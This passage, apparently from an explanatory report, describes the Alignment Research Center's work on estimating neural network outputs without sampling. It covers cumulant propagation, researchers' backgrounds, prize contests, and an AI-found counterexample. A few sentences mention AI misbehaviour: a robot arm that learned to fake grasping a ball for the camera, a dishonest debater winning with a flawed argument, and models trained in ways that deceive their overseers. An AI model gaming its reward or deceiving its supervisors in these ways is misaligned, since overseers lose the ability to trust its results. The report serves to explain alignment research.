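Algebraic number theory is closer to the failed prediction about Fermat's last theorem. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ describes an elliptic curve, on which known solutions can be combined to produce new ones. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which Robinson also read about at Oxford, concerns how many solutions such curves have. An algebraic number theorist would recognise at once why the solutions for n = 3 are not independent. But Robinson was not an author of the 2022 paper, and his later publications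 with ARC, on random networks and random products, use other mathematics. He seems to have needed the ability to learn new mathematics more than anything specific to Iwasawa theory.

Robinson now works independently in London, where he hopes to lead a group. According to MATS's *George Robinson*, for the Winter 2026 programme he offered to supervise theoretical projects on mechanistic estimation, heuristic explanations for mathematical statements, and the theory of heuristic arguments, including no-coincidence principles. Work on heuristic explanations could bring researchers back to problems like those in the 2022 survey. He asks that fellows have the same level of mathematics that ARC asks for and be willing to work in London, but he does not ask for number theory.

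### No known analytic number theorist

No analytic number theorist is known to have worked on heuristic estimation at ARC, but the earlier count includes six people whose fields are unknown, and one of them could have trained in the subject.

Tao is the analytic number theorist who most clearly influenced the work, and he did so through his blog. His 2012 post gives a heuristic justification of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of numbers that satisfy a + b = c. He has also worked on the independence of the Liouville function, and in 2016 he proved a weaker version of Chowla's conjecture for k = 2.

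ARC could use the standard examples without hiring a specialist, because Cramér's model and the correction for twin primes were already well known. An analytic number theorist would have been most useful for the plan to test estimators on a large collection of heuristic arguments, many of which would have come from that field. Since 2025, ARC has instead judged its methods by whether they match or beat random sampling, and running that test on a neural network requires no number theory.

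## What did probability and statistical physics contribute?

To estimate a network's average output without sampling, researchers need to describe how the distribution of random inputs changes from layer to layer. Most of the tools for this come from probability, and some come from statistical physics, the study of systems with many interacting parts. Mike Winer is the only known physicist at ARC, which has no known probabilist.

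### Mike Winer's route from quantum chaos

Winer's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in physics from MIT (2015–2019), a doctorate in physics from the University of Maryland (2019–2024), a postdoctoral post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton (2024–2025) and then work at ARC. His dissertation, *Spectral Statistics, Hydrodynamics and Quantum Chaos*, is about the energy levels of quantum systems. A chaotic system has too many levels to calculate one by one, so physicists look for statistical patterns in the gaps between them. These patterns often match those in the gaps between the eigenvalues of a random matrix.

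Winer's other subject, spin glasses, is closer to ARC's May 2026 paper on random networks than energy levels, which play no part in the paper. A spin glass is a magnet in which the forces between atoms are random. Some forces push a pair of atoms to point the same way and others push them to point opposite ways, so no arrangement satisfies all the forces. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Michael Winer* links his work on glasses to deep learning. According to MATS's *Michael Winer (Mike Winer)*, he studies how large numbers of objects that obey simple rules can produce complex behaviour such as magnetism, glassiness, "or scoring 87% on GPQA", a test of graduate-level science questions.

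He had begun to treat neural networks as physical systems by 2024. Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, replaced each neuron with a spin, a tiny magnet that points up or down, and used each weight as the force between two spins. They showed, by averaging over all random networks of the same shape, that the resulting spin system is a layered version of a standard spin glass when the weights are random.

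That calculation no longer works once training begins, because a trained network is a single object with no collection to average over. The three physicists switched to the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer equations, which use the actual weights of one system to find its possible stable states. They applied these equations to networks they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. During training, the glass quickly disappeared and a hidden order replaced it. As training continued, this order survived at higher and higher temperatures.

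### One network or the average of many

ARC's problem also concerns one particular network. Physicists call disorder "quenched" if it stays fixed, after the rapid cooling that freezes atoms in place. Wu and colleagues call an average quenched if the network's weights stay fixed and only the inputs vary, which is the average ARC wants. They call an average over the random choice of weights "annealed", and point out that most theory of wide random networks concerns annealed averages.

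An annealed average would be useless for ARC's purpose, because finding out how often a particular model fails requires the figure for that model. The average output over all random networks is exactly zero, since the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, but the average output of one particular network is usually not zero. For a network with one wide hidden layer of ReLU neurons and the paper's scale of weights, it is typically about 0.8 above or below zero.

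In *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (2025), Winer and Princeton's Boris Hanin also fixed the weights and varied the inputs. They wanted to know which inputs give a random network an unusually large negative output. They treated the output H as a Hamiltonian, a function that gives a system's energy, so these inputs became the system's low-energy states. Their main quantity, Z, is the average of e^(−βH) over Gaussian inputs, where a larger β gives low-energy inputs more influence.

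Their simplest example shows why the kind of average matters. A network with no hidden layers multiplies each of N inputs by a random weight and adds up the results. For a typical network, the logarithm of Z is about Nβ²/2. The logarithm of the average Z over all networks is −(N/2) ln(1 − β²). With N = 100 and β = 0.5, these are 12.5 and 14.4, so Z is about 270,000 for a typical network but averages about 1.8 million, because a few networks with unusually large weights dominate the average.

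Winer and Hanin used the replica trick, a method from spin-glass physics, to calculate the average logarithm for networks with hidden layers. They averaged Zⁿ for whole numbers n, where Zⁿ describes n copies of a network with the same weights, and then extended the resulting formula to n = 0. Because this extension is not rigorous, they checked their results against an independent calculation for linear networks and against simulations of 50 random networks of width 200. With a sine function in one hidden layer, the extreme inputs gathered in a few separate clusters, whereas with ReLU they gathered in a single region.

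They also found an apparent difference between random and trained networks. They assumed that the distances between clusters follow a rule common in spin glasses, under which no side of a triangle is longer than both of the others. But in trained language models, the representations of "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" roughly form a parallelogram, and no parallelogram can satisfy that rule.

The logarithm of Z connects this work to ARC's. Apart from alternating signs, its derivatives at β = 0 are the mean, variance and higher cumulants of one network's output. ARC's algorithm also tracks cumulants, and it returns the mean. But Winer and Hanin calculated what is typical of random networks, while ARC needed a procedure that takes the weights of one network and gives an answer for that network. The Thouless–Anderson–Palmer equations are closer to ARC's algorithm in this respect, though Wu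 and colleagues do not name them as a source.

### Checking a cumulant by hand

The first cumulant of a variable is its mean. The second cumulant of two variables is their covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is the error in the presumption of independence. The third cumulant of three variables is the average of their product minus the contributions of their means and covariances, and the pattern continues for larger groups.

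In general, the average of a product equals a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For Gaussian variables, every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so cumulants of these orders measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

Suppose X and Y are standard Gaussian variables with correlation 0.1, and we want the covariance of their squares. X² and Y² each average 1, so under independence X²Y² would average 1 and the covariance would be 0. To check, we divide the four factors X, X, Y and Y into groups. The means and the higher cumulants are zero, so only groups of two contribute:

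- If we pair X with X and Y with Y, we get 1 × 1 = 1.
- If we pair the first X with the first Y, and the second X with the second Y, we get 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- If we pair the first X with the second Y, and the second X with the first Y, we get 0.01 again.

The average of X²Y² is therefore 1.02, and the covariance of X² and Y² is 0.02, or 2 × 0.1². The first pairing alone gives the guess that assumes independence, and the pairings that link an X to a Y account for all of the covariance. Wu and colleagues use a general version of this rule to pass cumulants through a network's activation functions. They draw each grouping as a diagram and keep only the connected diagrams.

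Squaring also destroys the Gaussian shape, since X² has a third cumulant of 8 and a Gaussian has a third cumulant of 0. The next layer of a wide random network largely restores the shape. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of 256 independent squares by either +1/16 or −1/16 at random and adds the results. The sum has a variance of 2, the same as a single square, but its third cumulant is typically only about 8/256, or 0.03. This is an example of the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian. It is also why a few low-order cumulants can describe a wide random network so well.

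### Cumulant propagation, step by step

Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced cumulant propagation in a 2022 paper for arithmetic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications. Wu and colleagues developed it for multilayer perceptrons with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n. The task is to estimate the average of each output over independent standard Gaussian inputs, given the weights.

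The user chooses a maximum order K, and the algorithm then works through the network:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At a matrix multiplication, it calculates each new cumulant as a weighted sum of the old cumulants of the same order. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At an activation function, it replaces the function with a Hermite expansion fitted to each neuron's mean and variance, then adds up the most important diagrams.
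4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer and returns the first cumulant of each output.

Only step 3 is approximate. For example, with K = 2, two neurons might have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1 before a ReLU. The algorithm multiplies their covariance by 1/2 for each neuron and gets 0.025. The exact answer for Gaussian values is 0.0258, so the estimate is about 3% too low. In a wider network the covariances are smaller, which makes the approximation more accurate.

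The same shortcut fails for a neuron paired with itself. It would give a variance of 0.25 after the ReLU instead of the correct 0.341, and a wider network would not reduce this error. The algorithm therefore calculates variances separately, from the average of the squared activation. At higher orders, Wu and colleagues use what they call power cumulants to do the same for every cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, they make a second correction by also tracking one number that summarises the next order, which for K = 1 is the total variance of a layer. When they removed both corrections, the algorithm's error no longer fell as the network got wider, and the algorithm could not compete with sampling.

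### What the theorem guarantees

Running a network once takes about n² operations, because each layer multiplies by an n × n matrix. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of about ε², so it takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the basic version of cumulant propagation takes no more time than this, up to a constant factor. Its squared error is of order 1/n with K = 1, 1/n² with K = 2, and so on, so the user picks the smallest K that meets the target error.

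A faster version takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling. It saves time by storing the cumulants more compactly. A complete table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries, or about 17 million for a width of 256. The researchers found a factorised form with about n² entries, or roughly 65,536 at that width, that the algorithm can keep through every layer. The same approach saves a factor of n at each higher order.

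The guarantee for the faster version has several conditions:

- The number of hidden layers must stay fixed while the width grows.
- The activation functions must be polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the researchers believe that they could extend the proof to it.
- The target squared error must be no larger than about 1/n². For a width of 256, and ignoring constants, that is an accuracy for which sampling would need at least 65,000 runs.
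- The target must not shrink faster than every power of 1/n, since K would then have to grow without limit.

The guarantee also concerns the average error over random weights, so the error could be larger for some individual networks. Even so, it gives cumulant propagation a much stronger justification than the replica trick has. In his June 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center, Winer gives examples of heuristics that include treating any distribution as Gaussian and any function as a low-degree polynomial. Cumulant propagation uses refined versions of both, but Wu and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting average error for this class of networks.

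### Results at width 256

The experiments used ReLU, which the theorem does not cover, so they tested more than the theorem's constant factors. The researchers ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs to find the right answers, then compared each method's squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations.

With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, cumulant propagation outperformed sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the faster versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With eight, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of 10. Results for GELU and tanh activations were similar to those for ReLU.

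Rare events matter most for ARC's wider aims. To test these, the researchers replaced the last activation function with a step that gives 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a small probability. With 5,695 runs, sampling was worse than answering zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. With a similar amount of computing, cumulant propagation with K = 3 had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around two in a million. It beat every alternative until the probabilities fell to nearly two in a hundred million.

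The second-best method used sampling to estimate the first three cumulants of each input to the final step, then calculated the probability from them. It did better than a similar method that used only the mean and variance, so the third cumulant helps. Cumulant propagation also calculates that cumulant more accurately than sampling does.

The results for training were weaker. The algorithm's estimates are differentiable, so a programmer can adjust a network's weights to lower the estimated error. Wu and colleagues used this to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, without running either network on any examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Its errors also tend to point in the same direction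 at every step, whereas the random errors of ordinary training partly cancel.

The advantage over sampling was also generally smaller in running time than in operation count. The researchers blame inefficient code and expect a better implementation to fix most of the difference.

### Where the method stops working

The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows with depth in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, and their experiments roughly agree. Doubling the number of layers would multiply the error by 16 when K = 4, while sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse. Nobody yet knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones as the target error shrinks to zero.

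A physicist would recognise this kind of failure, because cumulant propagation works like a large-N expansion, and such expansions can break down. A large-N expansion describes a system of many parts as a simple limit plus corrections in powers of 1/N. Winer co-wrote a 2025 paper about a model in which such an expansion fails, but his publications do not show whether that experience shaped ARC's algorithm.

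Trained weights are a bigger obstacle. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the last layer of weights is trained. Training may select weights that make the high-order cumulants the largest, so an algorithm that discards those cumulants may discard most of the answer. ARC instead approximated the network by a polynomial and gave the estimator the polynomial's coefficients as advice. Each cumulant of the output is then an infinite sum of products of those coefficients. In 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force only when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input.

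For networks in which every layer is trained, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part, an idea they take from Terence Tao's work on structure and randomness in the primes. Cumulant propagation might then handle the random part, but they leave the details for later.

Real inputs are not independent Gaussian variables either. In his post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer says that researchers can learn the distribution of inputs from samples, because nobody has optimised the world to deceive them in the way that training might optimise a model. Suppose an input x is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 1, and we want to estimate the average of x² from T samples. Averaging the squares of the samples gives a squared error of 6/T. We can reduce this to about 4/T by estimating the mean of x from the samples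 and using it to calculate the average of x². Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC had spent very little time on such problems.

### Sorting the steps by field

The clearest contribution from physics is the set of diagrams. Wu and colleagues describe them as essentially the diagrams used in cluster expansions, a technique for systems of many interacting particles, and cite a 1980 survey by V. A. Malyshev. The original diagrams connect points in pairs, and the ARC version also connects larger groups to handle cumulants of the third order and above.

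Physicists had also developed a similar algorithm. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues explained in *Physical Review Research* how to propagate cumulants through multilayer perceptrons, and they trained small models this way. Their program and error analysis covered only means and covariances. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order and worked out how its error depends on width.

The cumulants, the central limit theorem and the Gaussian averages behind step 3 come from probability and statistics. A special case of the diagram formula, for a step function of Gaussian variables, appeared in the statistics journal *Biometrika* in 1941. For two variables, it gives the correction for two half-spaces. Physicists also use cumulants routinely, as derivatives of log Z, so this contribution can't be cleanly separated from that of physics.

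The comparison of running times comes from theoretical computer science, and the researchers take their definition of an ε that does not shrink too fast from a cryptography text by Oded Goldreich. To decide which parts of a cumulant table to track, they divide the table into pieces that rotations do not mix, a method from harmonic analysis and representation theory.

These labels describe the techniques, not the people who used them. The paper's acknowledgements credit Neyman with work that helped inspire the project, but they do not specify whether Winer contributed the diagrams or whether Lecomte contributed the running times.

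Other physicists and mathematicians had smaller roles. Hanin wrote one paper with Winer. Wu and colleagues cite Hanin's research on the cumulants of random networks, but they don't list him as an author or thank him. They thank the physicist Jess Riedel for comments on drafts, and the Alignment Research Center thanks him for comments on a related post, but neither credits him with work on the algorithm.

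Winer seems to have been the main link to other physicists. The same US Department of Energy grant supported his paper with Hanin and his work on ARC's paper. In 2025 he gave a talk called "Heuristic Estimation of Neural Network Outputs" at a workshop on AI and physics in New York and again at Yale.

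## How did outside academics take part?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has never had more than a few full-time researchers, so it has looked for help from people who stay in their own jobs. Mike Winer thinks the search for mechanistic estimators suits these collaborators well, because specialists can work on classes of functions they already know. In June 2026 he wrote for ARC that its researchers still learned important lessons from every new architecture they tried.

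Problems about real-world data were harder to share. ARC had by then reduced them to a series of bounded technical questions, but Winer said these required too much background for outsiders. He thought ARC could, with some work, separate out some self-contained pieces for academics. He was more worried about what a model should be aligned to. Productive work on that question requires a good understanding of both ARC's methods and the rest of alignment research, and he knew of few people who had both.

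An outsider can work alone on a problem if it is stated exactly, there is a known result to beat, and they can recognise a solution without knowing why ARC wants it. Estimating the average output of a random network meets these conditions, because anyone can compare an estimator's error with that of sampling. Describing a trained network's structure to an estimator does not yet meet them, because ARC has not decided what form the description should take.

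### The matrix completion prizes

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 for solving each of two problems, described in *Prizes for matrix completion problems*. The first is about tables of covariances, which are always positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the variables has a negative variance. Given only some of the entries, including the variances on the diagonal, the problem is to determine whether the gaps can be filled so that the whole table is positive semidefinite.

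For example, we can picture four variables with variance 1 as arrows of length 1, where the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.9 means an angle of about 26°. If variables 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 all have a correlation of 0.9, then arrows 1 and 4 are at most 78° apart. A correlation of −0.9 between variables 1 and 4 would require an angle of 154°. So no values for the two missing entries are consistent with the four known correlations, although each known correlation is possible on its own.

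ARC wanted an algorithm that could decide this for n variables and m known entries in time roughly proportional to n × m. For 1,000 variables and 10,000 known entries, that is about 10 million steps, ignoring smaller factors. The usual ways of checking even a complete table take about n³ steps, or a billion for 1,000 variables. Entrants could also win by using a hardness assumption already in the literature to prove that no such algorithm exists.

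The offer lasted three months for each problem. ARC expected a solution to be about as clear as a paper at STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference. If the result became a significant part of a paper, ARC would invite the winner to be a co-author. ARC explained that the problems came from its search for a fast estimator of quantities such as the variance of a network's output, but people could solve them without understanding that search.

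Nobody solved either problem completely. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results*, ARC gave three $500 awards for partial progress. Elad Hazan had solved a related problem. Shalev Ben-David showed how to reduce the question to computing the gamma 2 norm, a measure of a matrix's size that complexity theorists also use. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos shared the third award for an argument that the first problem was hard.

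In a comment on *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, Stavrianos and Bagchi considered filling every gap in the table with zero. Checking the result means finding out whether the table's smallest eigenvalue is negative. They doubted that anyone could do this quickly to high precision, but noted that they had not proved it. Zero is also sometimes the wrong choice. For example, if two variables each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62.

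Precision turned out to be the main obstacle. ARC would accept a table whose eigenvalues were no lower than −ε, but it wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Tightening ε from a thousandth to a millionth doubles that logarithm but multiplies 1/ε by 1,000. By the end of the contest, ARC guessed that the running time would have to grow polynomially with 1/ε, and that even an algorithm of this weaker kind would be challenging to find. After the contest closed, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented solutions of this kind.

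The contest also helped the Alignment Research Center (ARC) revise its goals. At the start of 2023, ARC wanted an estimator that never gave a negative variance for any weighted sum. After the contest and a related hardness proof by Eric Neyman, it expected to require this only for a particular sum that came with a proof that it was non-negative. The awards totaled $1,500. For its earlier contest on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

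Stavrianos, one of the winners, later contributed to the Alignment Research Center's work on very small networks.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's next contest was closer to its main research than its earlier prizes, which Hilton and colleagues described in the announcement as either more educational or less central to ARC's agenda. They asked outsiders to improve on the algorithm for random networks that ARC had published in May 2026. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step is to update the estimator as training changes the network. Hilton expects the inductive step to be much harder, and ARC did not include it in the contest.

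ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants wrote a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron in its last layer over Gaussian inputs. They could use any method, including sampling. The organisers changed the networks from one round to the next:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
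| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Main prizes | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In every round, the computing allowance was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, the organisers found the answers by running each network on roughly a billion inputs, about 15,000 times as many.

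An entry's score was its mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing allowance it used, with a minimum multiplier of one half. Lower scores were better, so a less accurate program could win by using less computing. In Phase 1, one entry had an error of 2.43 × 10⁻⁷ and scored 1.44 × 10⁻⁷. Another had a smaller error, 2.18 × 10⁻⁷, but scored worse, at 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, because it used more computing.

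The prize for the top score in Phase 2 was $50,000. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also awarded, at its discretion, a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favoured new mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or code that nobody could explain. Entrants could use AI models but had to disclose how much they relied on them. Prizewinners also had to release their code under an open-source licence, as the organisers explained in AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*.

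### What the entrants tried

ARC had expected the best methods to be mechanistic, but the best in Phase 1 were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. An entrant's survey of published methods, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), helps to explain this. Small errors in the estimated averages pass from layer to layer almost undamped, so they build up over 32 layers. One team tested ARC's own third-order method and found that its improvement fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method was also unstable.

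Several teams still found a use for mechanistic estimates inside a sampling method. One technique, called a control variate, works as follows:

1. Run the network on random inputs and average its output.
2. On the same inputs, average a simpler quantity that tends to rise and fall with the output.
3. Calculate the true average of the simpler quantity mechanistically.
4. Use the error in step 2 to correct the average from step 1.

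If the two quantities have a correlation of 0.9, the best correction leaves 19% (1 − 0.9²) of the sampling variance. One team used neurons in the sixth layer as the simpler quantity and reduced its error by a factor of 2.39 on networks it had not used for tuning. But the correction is only as accurate as the calculation in step 3, which becomes unreliable in deep networks.

Another team used rough mechanistic estimates to sort the neurons into those whose input is nearly always negative, those whose input is nearly always positive, and the rest. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive, so the team could calculate the first two groups with little compute and use most of its samples on the third. Its method had the lowest error of any published method.

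Two other teams independently replaced random inputs with the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. Only the direction of an input matters, because multiplying the input of one of these networks by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The set comes from Kerdock codes, which mathematicians first developed to correct errors in messages. The entrants brought in techniques from coding theory, numerical integration and statistics that had played little part in ARC's algorithm.

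It is hard to tell whether they trained in those fields, or how many were academics, because most took part under usernames. One of them scanned 1,405 graded submissions, but each team could make up to 50 a day, so the number of entrants is also unclear. Entrants could also have used sophisticated methods without having advanced training. One wrote in a survey reply that AI tools had done most of the work, and that a more physical understanding of the concepts might have helped in finding new ideas.

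The survey covers only people who chose to publish. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an update from 18 August, covers 14 more write-up topics. The leading entries in the first survey had errors of a few billionths, roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published entries, and came with no explanation. Errors that small are not far above the random error in the organisers' own answers, so some of these programs may have been fitting that noise. To guard against this, the organisers planned to decide the prizes on networks that no entrant had seen.

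For Phase 2 they made the networks wider and shallower, to give mechanistic methods like ARC's a better chance. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If ARC's conjecture about its methods' errors is right, this would reduce the squared error of a second-order method by a factor of about 64. The change makes a mechanistic method more likely to win, but a win would not show that such methods can handle the deeper networks of Phase 1.

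Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. An entrant said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but the organisers do not appear to have published the results by early December. AIcrowd also planned a workshop for 11 and 12 December at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where researchers from outside alignment could hear about the methods.

### Talks and informal help

Talks have been another way to reach academics, and Winer spoke in 2025 to audiences interested in physics and AI. Listeners can take up a problem afterwards without a contract or prize, so it is hard to trace what the talks achieved. Collaboration is easier to trace. University computer scientists such as Andrea Lincoln and Scott Aaronson co-wrote papers on ARC's questions, and Winer was an outside collaborator before he joined the staff.

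Other people, such as Jess Riedel, have commented on drafts. Hilton also thanks the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving for comments on his post about random networks. Commenting takes far less time than visiting, but it requires enough background to spot a draft's problems.

### When AI can solve the problem

Stating a problem exactly makes it easier to give both to an academic and to an AI model. ARC learned this from a conjecture that its staff and visiting researchers worked on for about six months, as Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) explain in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*.

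The conjecture was a stronger form of the matching sampling principle. After t runs of a network, the squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/t. The sum of these errors as t increases is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 7.5 after 1,000 terms and 14.4 after a million. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which the total stays finite. Its errors would have to shrink only slightly faster than those of sampling.

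The researchers wanted a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". If mechanistic estimators could always beat sampling by a small margin, an AI system could search for any estimator that did so. The team found estimators that beat sampling by that margin on several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

Just as they were about to release the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified in the proof checker Lean. It refutes a version of the conjecture that counts queries instead of computing time, which makes the main version very likely false. It does not refute the matching sampling principle itself. The substitute had another weakness, because some sampling methods that spread their inputs evenly also keep the total finite, even though they are not mechanistic.

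Hilton and colleagues estimate that work on the problem took about a person-year. They call it a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because they think they should have foreseen that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. This makes a contest like the one in 2023 harder to justify, unless ARC first checks that an AI model cannot solve the problem more cheaply.

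### Other employers and funders

Mathematicians who want to work on AI safety can also find support from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which funds outside research through its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* sets out problems for specialists in that field. For each topic, it explains why the problem matters, separates established questions from those on which AISI knows of no earlier work, and suggests reading. This gives newcomers some of the background that Winer thinks ARC's problems about real data still require.

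Many of the questions would suit the kinds of people ARC has hired. One is whether a few large-scale variables can describe how a network with billions of parameters learns, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. Several others involve singular learning theory, which Wilson Wu worked on before he joined ARC. But most of the questions are far less exact than ARC's contest problems. For example, AISI asks which training conditions lead a network to memorise its examples instead of learning a general rule, and the answer could take many forms.

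Irving was AISI's chief scientist before he co-founded Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that its researchers will combine small experiments with mathematical models of systems that don't exist yet. They hope to prove, in simplified settings, when a method of supervising AI works and when it fails.

One of the failures Irving wants to study came from an experiment in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. Irving says this is easy to describe mathematically, but nobody has a good solution. Resolution therefore needs people who can turn a vague worry into an exact problem, an ability ARC also looks for.

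AI companies recruit mathematicians too. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and soon afterwards announced he was joining OpenAI. He called AI safety the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. According to mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), he is on OpenAI's safety team. His move concerns AI safety in general, and he has no known connection to heuristic estimation.

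Tsimerman's reasons also concern the future of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he most loves being the first to solve a hard problem, and he worries that his field is in jeopardy. The podcast TOE describes his departure from academia as temporary and says he is grieving over it.

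## How did newcomers learn what they lacked?

A newcomer might lack some of the mathematics, experience with machine learning, or a clear idea of what the research was for. People have written far more about the last of these than about the other two. Dmitry Vaintrob and David Matolcsi, who both found ARC's aims hard to understand, have written at length about their time there. At least one of Mike Winer's talks in 2025 also led to a visit to ARC, and the visitor published an account of the visit. For everyone else, the evidence is mostly acknowledgements, short remarks and publication dates.

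### A physicist's two weeks

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, from December 2025, describes a statistical physicist's two-week visit to ARC. The physicist had met Winer at a workshop on AI and physics at the City University of New York. Soon afterwards Winer came to Yale to talk about his work with ARC, and over dinner he suggested that the physicist visit ARC when free.

The physicist had last followed AI safety research closely in 2022, when everyone seemed to be discussing mechanistic interpretability. They knew ARC's research only through the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The problem made sense to them as philosophy, but they had trouble seeing what experiments on real models it implied.

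By the time of the visit, ARC had organised its work around the matching sampling principle. The physicist recommends Eric Neyman's explanation of the principle, published a month before the visit, and compares estimating a model's failure rate from its structure to building a bridge, where engineers need quantitative physical reasons to expect the bridge to stand.

ARC gave the physicist several small research projects from its agenda that suited a background in statistical physics. The account doesn't name the problems. It describes the daily work as arguing with colleagues at a whiteboard about hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. Statistical physicists do a lot of this counting because a material's behaviour depends on how many arrangements its parts can take.

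Two weeks is too short to learn much new mathematics, and the physicist doesn't claim to have done so. ARC avoided this difficulty by choosing problems that suited the physicist, who enjoyed them and hoped to keep working on them but reported no finished result.

### Eric Neyman, from intern to mentor

Neyman first came to ARC while he was still choosing a career. He wrote in *My bargain with the EA machine* (Neyman, 2022) that he had a good sense of only two options, academia and quantitative finance, and would take a year off to try others, including AI alignment theory, experimental work on alignment, philosophy, forecasting and politics. He interned at ARC for four to five months, and by November 2022 he had co-written the paper on the presumption of independence with Christiano and Xu.

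Neyman probably had little mathematics to catch up on. His personal page lists work on auctions, a paper in the *Journal of Number Theory*, and several papers on combining expert opinions. That last subject resembles heuristic estimation, which requires weighing arguments that support different answers. He hasn't described what he studied during the internship, or how much he already knew about alignment.

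In *My thesis (Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology) explained*, Neyman writes that he hurried to finish his doctorate in seven semesters so that he could work on alignment. He was at ARC before he defended his thesis. In *Heuristic Arguments* (2023), he introduced himself as one of ARC's theoretical researchers and explained its aims to an outside audience. He began with the example of a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

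Neyman, a former intern, later mentored newcomers in ARC's MATS stream. He also wrote the November 2025 explanation that the visiting physicist recommended, which had helped the physicist understand the agenda.

### Gabriel Wu's thesis

Gabriel Wu did most of the work for his undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), as a visiting researcher at ARC. In it he thanks seven people there for their mentorship: Hilton, Christiano, Xu, Neyman, Lecomte, Robinson and Matolcsi. He seems to have learned from the group as a whole, though he doesn't specify what each person taught him. Much of his theoretical training came from Harvard, and he credits the computer scientist Madhu Sudan with teaching him over four years there to think like a theoretical computer scientist.

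One of the examples in the thesis came from Xu, and it introduces heuristic estimates without advanced mathematics. The problem is to estimate how many completed 9 × 9 Sudoku grids there are, where each row, column and 3 × 3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9.

1. There are 9⁸¹ ways to put a digit in every cell. Any given row, column or box is valid with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 1 in 1,068. Treating all 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids.
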